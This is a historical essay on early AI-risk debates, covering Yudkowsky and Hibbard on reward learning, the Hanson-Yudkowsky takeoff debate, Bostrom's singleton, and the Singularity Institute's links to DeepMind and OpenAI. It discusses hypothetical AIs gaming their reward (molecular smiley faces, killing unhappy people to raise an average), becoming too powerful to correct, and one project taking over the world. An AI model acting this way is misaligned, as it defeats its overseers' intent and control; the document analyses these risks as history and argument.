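By 2006 he no longer thought that common sense would come with intelligence. In a draft chapter on the risks of AI, he used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of failure, and imagined a superintelligence that fills space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. If each picture needs a million atoms, a gram of carbon would be enough for more than seven million pictures for every person alive in 2006. If the pictures count as happiness, the superintelligence would get far more reward from making them than from making people happy.

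Yudkowsky compared this to a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. All the training photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy days. The story may not be true, and Yudkowsky couldn't find a first-hand report of it, but he gave Hibbard a more careful version of the argument in their emails. In that version, an AI learns from 15 examples, in which three human smiles are good and 12 animals, boats and cars are bad, and later meets new kinds of object.

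| Object | In the training examples? | "A human smiling" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | Yes | Good | Good |
| Dog, cat or boat | Yes | Bad | Bad |
| Galaxy or tiny factory | No | Bad | Bad |
| Molecular smiley face | No | Bad | Good |

Both rules fit all the training examples. Yudkowsky's second set has 18 objects, which an AI could sort into good and bad in 262,144 ways, and the training examples alone don't logically rule out any of them. The AI's choice depends on which rules its design favors. Its programmers may not know what it has learned until it meets something new, and by then it may be too powerful to correct.

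Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human. He said that he had never proposed using simple neural networks, and that reinforcement learning was a general kind of problem that many methods might solve, including some not yet invented. He argued that people nearly always agree on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to agree with them if its reward depended on doing so.

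Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smile, but denied that it would therefore classify them as its builders wished. As in Bostrom's 1998 argument, an AI could know exactly what people mean by happiness and still work for something else. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had already replaced his fixed recogniser of happiness with one that would keep learning from people's expressions of agreement. This does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to define "agreeing with people" for the AI. Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

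Hibbard was right that one example can't prove that every form of reinforcement learning would fail, and he had good reason to want Yudkowsky to criticise his newer proposal. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he singled him out for publishing the idea, though many AI researchers had made similar mistakes. Hibbard now said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

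Hibbard had also been refining the reward. An AI that simply maximised average happiness could raise the average by killing unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 8 out of 10 and one has a happiness of 1, the average is 7.3, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies and drops out of the count. Hibbard proposed counting the dead as maximally unhappy. With the dead person counted at 0, the average falls to 7.2, so the AI has no reason to kill. The correction works for this failure, which had been foreseen, but Yudkowsky was more worried about failures that nobody would think of in time.

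### Giving up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In it, he called for researchers to relinquish, or stop developing, technologies that he thought could destroy humanity, including nanotechnology and intelligent machines. At a Stanford symposium that month, he put the chance of human extinction at between 30 and 50 per cent. He mostly talked about engineered diseases, which he feared a few deranged people might soon be able to make at home. He said little about how relinquishment would work, but mentioned arms-control treaties with inspections and strict liability for companies.

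An Extropian who attended told the list that many of Joy's concerns were valid, but that his approach was authoritarian and seemed designed to make him famous. Others on the stage also disagreed with Joy. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, described machines that would wait for broadcast instructions instead of carrying their own, which would make runaway copying less likely. This design would make the technology safer without requiring people to give it up, though it wouldn't stop an army from broadcasting instructions to attack.

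Joy and Yudkowsky both expected nanotechnology to be catastrophic, but Yudkowsky didn't believe that everyone would ever agree to stop developing it. One of his rules in *The Plan to Singularity* was to assume that, in any large group of people, at least one will do the thing you are worried about. He also rated relinquishment negatively in *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard, who wanted much more government control than Yudkowsky did, also thought a ban was hopeless, and noted that Joy was pessimistic about achieving one. Yudkowsky's rule is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last forever, but it is a weaker objection to a ban that only delays the technology, since a delay would be valuable if people used the time well.

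### Dai's alternative

In 2004, Wei Dai suggested to the Singularity Institute that it might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other routes to the singularity than by building an AI itself (quoted in Dai, 2025, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*). As an example, he proposed studying human cognition and planning for intelligence amplification, so that people would be ready when the technology arrived. He credits Vinge, who had listed intelligence amplification as a route to the singularity in 1993.

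Looking back, Dai argues that the Institute could have seen that its plan was bad without knowing how hard the technical problem was. A small team was unlikely to find every hidden flaw in a superintelligence, so it could never have been justifiably confident enough to launch one. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious, because it would never have launched, and reckless if it launched anyway. Success would also have given a few people power over the whole world, and most of the world would not have trusted them with it. He also thinks the plan predictably inspired others to join the race.

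Dai is mainly criticising the Institute's plan from around 2013, and he wants to influence strategy today, so his account isn't neutral. Some respondents doubted that the Institute had ever planned to build the AI itself. One remembered its staff as mainly trying to solve the technical problem and create a research field around it. For the early years, though, the documents support Dai. *The Plan to Singularity* and the preface Yudkowsky added in 2000 both describe the Institute's purpose as developing a seed AI.

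Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the Institute, partly as devil's advocate. He accepted that its plan was very bad but thought the alternatives were worse. He argued that someone was going to build a superintelligence, and that a large international project would have the same hidden flaws and give its leaders the same power. He also doubted that intelligence amplification would help. Most existing geniuses don't work on making AI safe, and he thought they had done more to advance dangerous AI. Having more of them might bring the same disaster sooner.

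Byrnes's argument about geniuses is a serious problem for Dai's proposal, which works only if the enhanced people are wiser as well as cleverer, or if AI research waits for them. Byrnes defends building the AI in much the same way that Yudkowsky did in 1999. Both argue that a small group should accept a terrible risk because the world will otherwise face a worse one that nobody can stop. For Yudkowsky that danger was nanotechnology, and for Byrnes it is other people's AI. The conclusion follows only if the worse danger can't be slowed down, and Yudkowsky's 1999 deadline for nanotechnology turned out to be far too early.

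Dai also asks why so few people raised these objections at the time. When he read Vinge's essay in college, he expected whole academic disciplines to study which route humanity should take to the singularity.

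## Whether one project could outrun the world

Dai's complaint that success would have given a few people power over the whole world depends on the assumption that one team could get far enough ahead to take that power. The Extropians were already arguing about whether this was possible in 1996, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it for about a month on the blog Overcoming Bias at the end of 2008.

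### Overnight, or after a series of lesser minds

In September 1996, Anders Sandberg complained that list members seemed to imagine superintelligence appearing out of nowhere, typically when a workstation at MIT transcends during the night and takes over the world. He thought that subhuman machine minds would almost certainly come first, then human-level ones and only then superhuman ones, and that people would learn about the dangers along the way. He also thought that a superintelligence would have limits, and that it would have "many human-sized beings to deal with, and armies of dog-sized beings", as well as trillions of Lilliputians.

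Clemmensen replied on 10 September that this was plausible but his own scenario, in which a person and a computer together form the first superintelligence, was more likely. The person would probably be trying to create a superintelligence, so the pair would use each gain to get the next. Clemmensen assumed that Sandberg's subhuman minds were programs with no human part, and he didn't expect superintelligence to come from those. His reply answers half of the objection, because a partnership that includes a person starts at human level and doesn't have to wait for a long series of lesser machines. But others would still be close to its level, because other experimenters have workstations too.

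A week earlier, Bostrom had guessed that a malicious AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades if it were the only advanced AI in the world. Clemmensen thought it would need only weeks. He added that even an AI without that aim was likely to destroy humanity as a side effect, unless preserving humanity was one of its goals.

Hanson joined the exchange on 22 September. He wrote that people, companies and nations can all change themselves rapidly, but that rapid changes that are also useful are much harder to find. Clemmensen answered that a superintelligence could understand and reprogram itself. When Hanson asked why it would understand itself any better than people do, Clemmensen said that nobody understood the basics of human thought, but engineers did understand computers, so an entity that was partly a computer could improve that part. Hanson compared this to the world economy,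 which people also understand in outline and can improve, though each improvement usually helps only a little. Clemmensen thought the comparison was wrong because computing capability had doubled every 18 months for thirty years. He said companies that used their own computers or programming tools to build the next generation were already "primitive precursors" of his entity, but they weren't yet concentrating on improving themselves, and their people and machines didn't work together closely enough for a runaway process.

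Hanson doubted that the doubling rate depended much on the researchers' intelligence. If it did, he argued, companies would pay a higher premium for the cleverest people. He thought good ideas were plentiful and that most of the expense lay in trying them out, which the world market for computers paid for. The argument about pay is weaker than it looks, because no employer in 1996 could hire someone who thought a thousand times faster than everyone else. Hanson also replied more directly that closely integrated groups had already tried to improve themselves in this way, with poor results. Sandberg asked for details, and Hanson (1996), in *Self-Augmetatation Teams*, named the group that Douglas Engelbart led at SRI, a research institute in California. The group had invented the computer mouse, but its focus on itself had made it hard to build tools useful to other people.

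In May 1998, Clemmensen concluded from his scenario that the first superintelligence could improve its computer half so fast that there was no reason to expect a second one before the first had taken over the world. Three days later, he compared this "spike" with what he took to be Sandberg's view, the "swell".

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or a few | Much of the research community, or society as a whole |
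| Length of the transition | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One | Probably many |

The two views differ over what happens after somebody discovers a way to raise intelligence. In a spike, the discoverers become intelligent enough to find the next method quickly by themselves, while in a swell the next problem still needs a laboratory full of specialists. In a swell, if a group working on computer displays finds a better way to present information, a group working on networks reads about it, adopts it and takes the lead by making the next advance.

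Clemmensen conceded that history supported the swell, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all made people more capable without causing a spike. He argued, however, that a spike can happen only once, so past events are no guide. Those events can't rule out a spike, but for the same reason they don't support his belief that one is coming.

### A world with one power at the top

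If a spike left one superintelligence in charge, the result would be what Bostrom called a singleton. On 8 September 1998, he defined it as a power with no external competition, limited only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future".

In a post that November, Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that its goal might be to let humans and posthumans live as they liked without coercion. He cared more about whether the world could act efficiently as a whole. In a paper on space colonisation, Hanson had described colonists who burn up the resources of the cosmos in a race to expand. A singleton would prevent that race and the waste it caused. Bostrom also disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that what came after the singularity could take care of itself. He thought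 that several futures might be possible, and that human choices up to the last moments before the singularity might decide between them.

Bostrom (2005) gave the fullest version in *What is a Singleton?*, which lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine as possible examples. A singleton could even form without a government, if everyone came to accept the same basic values or if a moral code that rewarded its followers spread to everybody. Its great advantage is that it could solve problems that independent powers can't solve separately, such as arms races. But there would be no outside power to correct a bad singleton, which is the great danger. When one country adopts ruinous policies today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and better ideas can enter from abroad.

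By this time Bostrom was making a weaker claim, that intelligent life from Earth would *eventually* form a singleton. He considered this "more likely true than not". Part of his evidence was the growth of human organisation from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. This trend is some support for a slow merger of governments, but it is little evidence of whether a laboratory could form a singleton in a week.

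In a separate argument about laboratories, Bostrom says that a project with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up. A project willing to sabotage its rivals would therefore need to get far enough ahead only once, instead of staying ahead year after year as a company in a competitive market must.

### Dreams of self-sufficiency

In 1996, Clemmensen claimed that molecular manufacturing would let anyone with a design, matter and energy drop out of the world economy. Hanson replied that making objects is only part of what an economy does, because people also have to invent products, market them and retool for new ones. Hanson (1999) extended this reply to similar forecasts in *Dreams of Autarky*, posted to the list on 9 September. He argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency.

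Hanson thought this was an evolved bias. For most of history people lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and human minds still picture the ideal community that way. But modern people are rich because of a worldwide division of labour. They buy goods from distant places, made with parts and materials from other distant places, and the gains from specialisation far exceed the cost of transport.

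In the revised essay of 2001, Hanson applied the idea to six dreams, including space colonies, private law and nanotechnology. About 15 per cent of economic output went on manufacturing, and about 5 per cent on the machines and other physical capital that manufacturers use. He argued that control over individual atoms would directly make only that capital cheap. Even if it became free, the world would save about 5 per cent of its output, which would be welcome but not revolutionary. A box that could make anything would also need to automate design of the production process, quality control, waste management and error recovery, and Hanson thought this required AI far beyond what existed.

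Hanson called Clemmensen's and Yudkowsky's kind of scenario a "local singularity", in which one small group advances so rapidly that it takes over everything. It requires a technology with two unusual properties. Progress in it must depend only on advances in the same field, which the group can keep producing by itself, and that progress must be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that nobody had yet seen one. Chip design, for example, kept getting harder, and the industry kept up only because a richer world could spend more on it. He expected software as a whole to become much more intelligent than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a human in conversation.

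Yudkowsky didn't defend the most extreme version. In a discussion of nanotechnology that September, he wrote that a sudden takeover would require at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and more likely a large country. A small laboratory might manage it only if AI could already do much of the design work. But he thought even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries if its owners could get past security and set off small explosions in the right places. Hanson accepted the point about size and changed the essay, but he thought the rest of Yudkowsky's argument vastly underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world.

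The following July, another member, Chris Hibbert, wrote that people who feared a takeover, such as Bill Joy and Yudkowsky, assumed that somebody would make a breakthrough far ahead of everyone else. He thought Hanson's essay should have stressed how much inventors depend on one another too. Hanson said he had emphasized this less because the case for it was "not quite as strong", though still reasonably strong.

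This concession is important because a leading AI project could buy its electricity, chips and food from the world economy like any other company, so needing those goods would not stop it from pulling ahead. Only depending on other people's discoveries would, and Hanson was less sure about that kind of dependence.

### UberTool and Engelbart

On 12 November 2008 Hanson opened his long debate with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, along with contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

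If tool A helps to improve tool B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A, all three can get better together. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a firm, UberTool, that claims to have found a set of tools that will start another such storm. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

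Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal or human brains. He would also distrust a founder who talked about discounted cash flow and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't behave like that.

Hanson then returned to Engelbart, his example from 1996. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart had proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. His team built many of them, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson considered these conditions close to ideal for UberTool's plan, because Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone and had a skilled team dedicated to building tools for building tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and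 the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software demonstrated would have helped Engelbart much. Tools depend on thousands of small insights, as Hanson had said of AI in 1998, and these usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. This fits what he had written in 1996 about the focus of Engelbart's team on itself. By building mainly for its own members, the team cut itself off from the users who could have supplied those insights.

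Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He objected that Engelbart's tools helped his engineers write, find and share things faster but didn't change the brains that did the inventing, so each improvement helped only a little in making the next. This is a good objection for seed AI, but Engelbart's history counts more heavily against Clemmensen, whose first superintelligence was a person with excellent software. That history is also an imperfect test of UberTool, because Engelbart showed his best inventions to a thousand people, and a company trying to take over the world would not have done that.

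### How quickly a lead leaks away

Hanson next asked what makes the best competitor in a market much better than the others. The gap tends to be large when a few choices determine quality, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when competitors start with very different resources. It tends to be small when firms buy from one another, because a winner's suppliers gain too. It also shrinks when information leaks and when firms share standards, which make it easier to use what they learn about a rival. Hanson thought leaks had become far more important over time. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread to many peoples, and he attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

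Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several, including how differently the competitors are built and whether they share values. Another, which he called "recursivity", was how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. On values, Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but that AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate.

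Neither man put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows how leaks and recursion interact. A leading project has an ability of 120 and its only rival has 100, so the leader is 20 per cent ahead. In each round, both projects improve through their own work, and the rival also copies some share of the leader's *extra* improvement. In the ordinary case, each project's own work improves it by 10 per cent a round. In the recursive case, that rate rises with ability, from 10 per cent at an ability of 100 to 12 per cent at 120 and 20 per cent at 200.

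| Share of the leader's extra improvement that leaks | Lead after 10 rounds, ordinary case | Lead after 10 rounds, recursive case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 182% |
| A quarter | 15% | 50% |
| Half | 12% | 16% |
| Three-quarters | 9% | 5% |

Without recursion, the lead never grows, and any leak reduces it. With recursion, the lead grows quickly if the leader can keep its secrets, but shrinks if half or more of its extra improvement leaks. If a quarter leaked and the process continued, the leader's ability would level off at three times its rival's, and if only a tenth leaked, at nine times. Whether three times would be enough to take over the world depends on the rival's defences and on how many rivals there are.

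Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how strongly an AI's self-improvement would compound and how much of the leading project's progress would leak to other projects. A sudden takeover by one project requires strong self-improvement and little leakage. If every project could copy the leader, even very strong self-improvement would produce many superintelligences.

### Insight against accumulated content

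Yudkowsky's main historical precedent was the origin of life. For billions of years before it, a star's long life had no effect on how the next star formed. Then a molecule appeared that copied itself, sometimes with errors. Some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves, so they made more copies, with further errors. This process searched by building on its own best results, and nothing else in the universe was doing anything similar.

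He used this to argue that the quality of a search matters more than the amount of material. If someone had replaced several tons of the first replicators with a few dozen modern cells, the total mass of life would have fallen almost to nothing, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and the mass would soon have recovered. A small AI project with a better way of thinking might similarly overtake a much larger world that lacked it.

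Hanson indicated that he didn't disagree with anything important in this history, but he disputed its relevance. Yudkowsky's own account gives a reason to doubt it too. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first replicator had no partners outside itself, so questions of sharing or trading improvements never arose. An AI project, however, would start in a world with thousands of other research groups, some trying to do the same thing.

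Yudkowsky thought it would still be difficult for projects to trade AI modules. If two AIs have different architectures, a module that works in one may be useless in the other, because it depends on how the rest of the first AI stores and uses knowledge. People can sell each other books and software, but not pieces of visual cortex. If so, a project would have to improve its AI largely by itself, and so would keep most of its gains.

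Hanson expected projects to adopt common standards so they could exchange parts, as other industries had done. He also thought Yudkowsky overrated architecture. He still agreed with the lesson Lenat had drawn from EURISKO, that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If most of an AI's ability consists of an enormous stock of knowledge, no small team can produce it all, and a project that buys, borrows and copies from others will beat one that works alone. Yudkowsky didn't think a well-designed mind would need so much help. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and later it could read the huge amount of material already in electronic form.

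This last reply weakens the connection Hanson made between content and trade. If the knowledge an AI needs is already public, a project can draw its content from the whole world without sharing anything in return. But its rivals can read the same material, so the project's lead would have to come from the design of its learner. The argument then returns to whether a few insights could make one learner much better than another, and how long their discoverers could keep them secret.

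### Odds, evidence and remaining differences

On 18 November Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed about. Machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. Programmers might write it directly or copy it from human brains. Some people should be working on how to make it friendly. The two men differed modestly about which method would succeed first. Hanson expected brain emulation, probably in two to six decades, and Yudkowsky expected a program written by people.

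Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. The gap is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests, since Hanson agreed that even a 1 in 200 chance of a machine taking over the world would justify some people preparing for it.

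They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on many kinds of event. He argued that the most useful description of a thing depends on the purpose, and gave the example of a hammer. Its length and conductivity matter when deciding whether it is safe to hold up in a lightning storm, but its colour and texture matter when deciding whether it would look good on a wall. For the arrival of machine minds, he thought the concepts of growth economics were suitable.

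Yudkowsky replied that it matters where such a category comes from. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other men, or from what its chemicals do to the nerves. Only the second method works for a case unlike any earlier one. He thought that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. As in 1998, he argued that Moore's law would be no guide once minds a million times faster had replaced human engineers.

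But this method gave him only what he called loose, qualitative conclusions. He was willing to say that progress would speed up, but not by how much. That conclusion casts doubt on a forecast that ignores the change of engineers, but it doesn't show that one project would win, because if minds a million times faster were available to everybody, every project would speed up.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence with that much extra speed made slower progress than human engineers. He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth jumps did not continue. Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half, so it would hardly have surprised him. To change his mind about a sudden takeover, he wanted an analysis as detailed as those in the literature on economic growth, using concepts that had proved useful on other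 events. He had asked for nearly the same thing in 1998.

Hanson had to summarize the case himself. His summary largely followed Yudkowsky's earlier argument about seed AI, and added that whatever grows faster eventually wins. It left out an important condition, that nobody else starts growing equally fast in the meantime. Yudkowsky offered a different version, which fits curves to the history of evolution, brains and science, then lets the output of the process improve the process itself. The result again depends on whether the feedback passes a threshold.

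When he closed his side of the debate in December, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, about sixty doublings, within roughly a week. That is one doubling every 2.8 hours, which Hanson considered far beyond what AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky was also prepared to accept a two-year takeoff, in which sixty doublings would mean one every 12 days.

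Hanson, Yudkowsky's main critic, forecast that after the next jump in growth the economy would double in a week to a month, which matched the slow end of Yudkowsky's range. Hanson expected the whole economy to grow at that rate, with ideas and goods flowing between its parts, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to do so alone. Rapid growth makes secrecy more valuable. When output doubles every 15 years, a competitor who is six months behind is about 2 per cent smaller. When it doubles every two weeks, six months allows thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times larger. Hanson's prediction of shared growth therefore requires discoveries to leak within days or weeks, much faster than they had leaked in any economy he had studied.

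## From the lists to institutes and AI companies

By the end of 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about how far ahead one small project could get, the Singularity Institute was eight years old and had held three public conferences. The investor Peter Thiel was a donor and adviser. Within two years he also invested in DeepMind, a new London company that aimed to build general AI, after Yudkowsky reportedly introduced him to its founders.

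### A charity founded by list members

The Timelines wiki dates the Institute's founding to 27 July 2000 and names three founders, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky through the Extropians list, where both men posted. Their connection is one of the best-documented links between the lists and a later organisation. The Institute stated its purpose on its tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The exact founding date is less certain, as some accounts give 22 July and Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, gives 2001, the year the Institute gained tax-exempt status and began taking donations. Yudkowsky announced the new status in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* and wrote that the Institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to others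 in the field.

The Institute still had few people in April 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. Tyler Emerson became director in March 2004. In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to the Silicon Valley millionaires who Yudkowsky had hoped would make it their favourite charity.

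Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, was the most important of them. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000, and he joined the Institute's advisory board before the appeal ended. The Institute raised the full amount, so with Thiel's match the appeal brought in $200,000, two-thirds of the three-year budget in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan. This support is well documented, since the appeal was public and Forbes (2009) also reported that Thiel had given more than $100,000. He and later his foundation remained important donors until 2015.

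These sums were large for the Institute but tiny by AI industry standards. In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft by two former employees, more than Thiel's first matching gift.

The Institute also paid for some AI development. In 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source general AI project built on software from Goertzel's company Novamente. Google's summer programme for student programmers funded 11 interns to work on it. Goertzel directed the Institute's part of the project until it became a lower priority, and he stepped down as research director in 2010. With OpenCog, the Institute returned for a while to open-source development, which Yudkowsky had dropped in 2000.

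### Recruiting through blogs

Yudkowsky's planned book on rationality turned into several hundred blog posts, known as the Sequences. He wrote most of them on Overcoming Bias and finished the series in April 2009, two months after he started LessWrong. In its account of its work in 2009, the Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it there. The Institute had a reason to make its projects look useful, but it was well placed to know where its fellows came from.

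The blogs reached people who would never have joined a mailing list for those already comfortable with superintelligence. A reader could arrive through a post on probability or self-deception and only later come across the argument about AI. Academic AI researchers were also beginning to notice these ideas. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time.

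### The Singularity Summits

The Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. It ran one every year until 2012, then sold the event to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The 2009 Summit in New York drew more than 800 people, over twice the Extropy Institute's paid-up membership in 1995. Forbes put the price of a weekend ticket at $498.

The main speakers in New York included Thiel, Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the software developer Stephen Wolfram and Aubrey de Grey, who studied ageing. Few of the main speakers were known for arguing on the lists. At a Summit, unlike on the lists, a researcher could meet someone in person who was able to finance a company.

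### How DeepMind found its first investor

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was interested in superintelligence long before he went to a Summit. He told TIME in 2023 that Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had led him to forecast a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. Then a software engineer, he took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003. Kurzweil is the decisive influence in this account, which is first-hand but was given more than twenty years later.

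Legg probably came across Yudkowsky's ideas at about the same time, because Goertzel, who was once his boss, was debating Friendly AI with Yudkowsky on SL4 in October 2000. This doesn't show how much Yudkowsky influenced Legg. There is firmer evidence of Legg's later connection to the Institute, whose Canadian branch awarded him a $10,000 prize for his research.

Legg also spoke to transhumanist groups. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg gave to 50 people at a meeting of the British group UKH+ in London in October 2009. The last of his 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. None of this makes him an Extropian, and in an undated interview on a fan wiki, Fandom's *Scenario*, he reportedly answered a question about extropian values with "Don't know much about extropians". Nobody has verified that the interview is genuine.

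Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, at University College London in 2009. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Millicosm's *Book Review* summarises *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. According to that summary, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel, who became an investor.

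Records from the time support part of this story. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a post on LessWrong, lists talks by all three men at that August's Summit. Hassabis spoke about combining neuroscience and machine learning in "a new approach to AGI". Thiel had advised the Institute for four years, so Yudkowsky could have made the introduction. The account of the conversation itself rests on a few people's memories. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and Hassabis has his own view of how his company began. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky only with "a role" in introducing the founders to their first funder.

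The Institute's circle helped DeepMind to start when money was hard to find. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype and another donor to the Institute, invested in DeepMind's later rounds, but his fund's stake was only about 1 per cent. In 2014 the founders sold the company to Google, which could pay for the computers and staff they needed.

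### Weaker links to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's connection to the lists is less direct. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind, tried to buy the company in 2014 but lost to Google. On Mallaby's account, he stayed bitter about this and helped to found OpenAI as a rival the next year. If so, Yudkowsky's introduction contributed to OpenAI through a dispute over DeepMind that had nothing to do with his arguments. The Spectator reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky more directly, as "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman knows his own reasons best, but his remark doesn't explain what Yudkowsky contributed or whether the other founders felt the same.

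Anthropic's connection to the Institute is even weaker. In 2011 Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, joined a phone call in which Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell discussed the Institute's work. Amodei therefore knew of the Institute ten years before Anthropic was founded, but the call isn't evidence that he agreed with it. GiveWell decided in 2012 not to recommend the Institute to donors.

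### The dispute over influence

In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build general AI grew out of the "TESCREAL bundle", their acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism. They say that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the promise of a distant utopia leads companies to neglect harm to people alive now. They also object to general AI as an engineering goal, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

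The historical part of their case has good support. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes AI safety and transhumanism as closely tied from 2000 to 2012, and names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders. The industry's name for its goal also came partly from this circle. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Goertzel. Hassabis now uses the older vocabulary as well. In June 2026 the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quoted his prediction that people will look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

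But the technical methods came from outside the mailing lists. Millicosm dates the current run of progress to AlexNet, the image-recognition program that Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto trained in 2012. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, and it ran on graphics chips. Researchers at Google later invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Neither required a theory of seed AI. According to Legg, Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio thought Legg's forecast "pretty crazy" until 2023, so at least two of the field's leaders were not trying to carry out a programme from the lists.

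Both histories can be true, since one concerns what the companies wanted to build and the other how they learned to build it. They conflict over what would have happened without the lists. Hassabis is the hardest to classify. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but that he shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded centre to build superintelligence. He could have taken this idea from Legg and from people who had read Bostrom, but Mallaby also connects it with the Manhattan Project and with *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who leads a team of prodigies in a war. With those models, Hassabis might have arrived at the same plan without help from any transhumanist.

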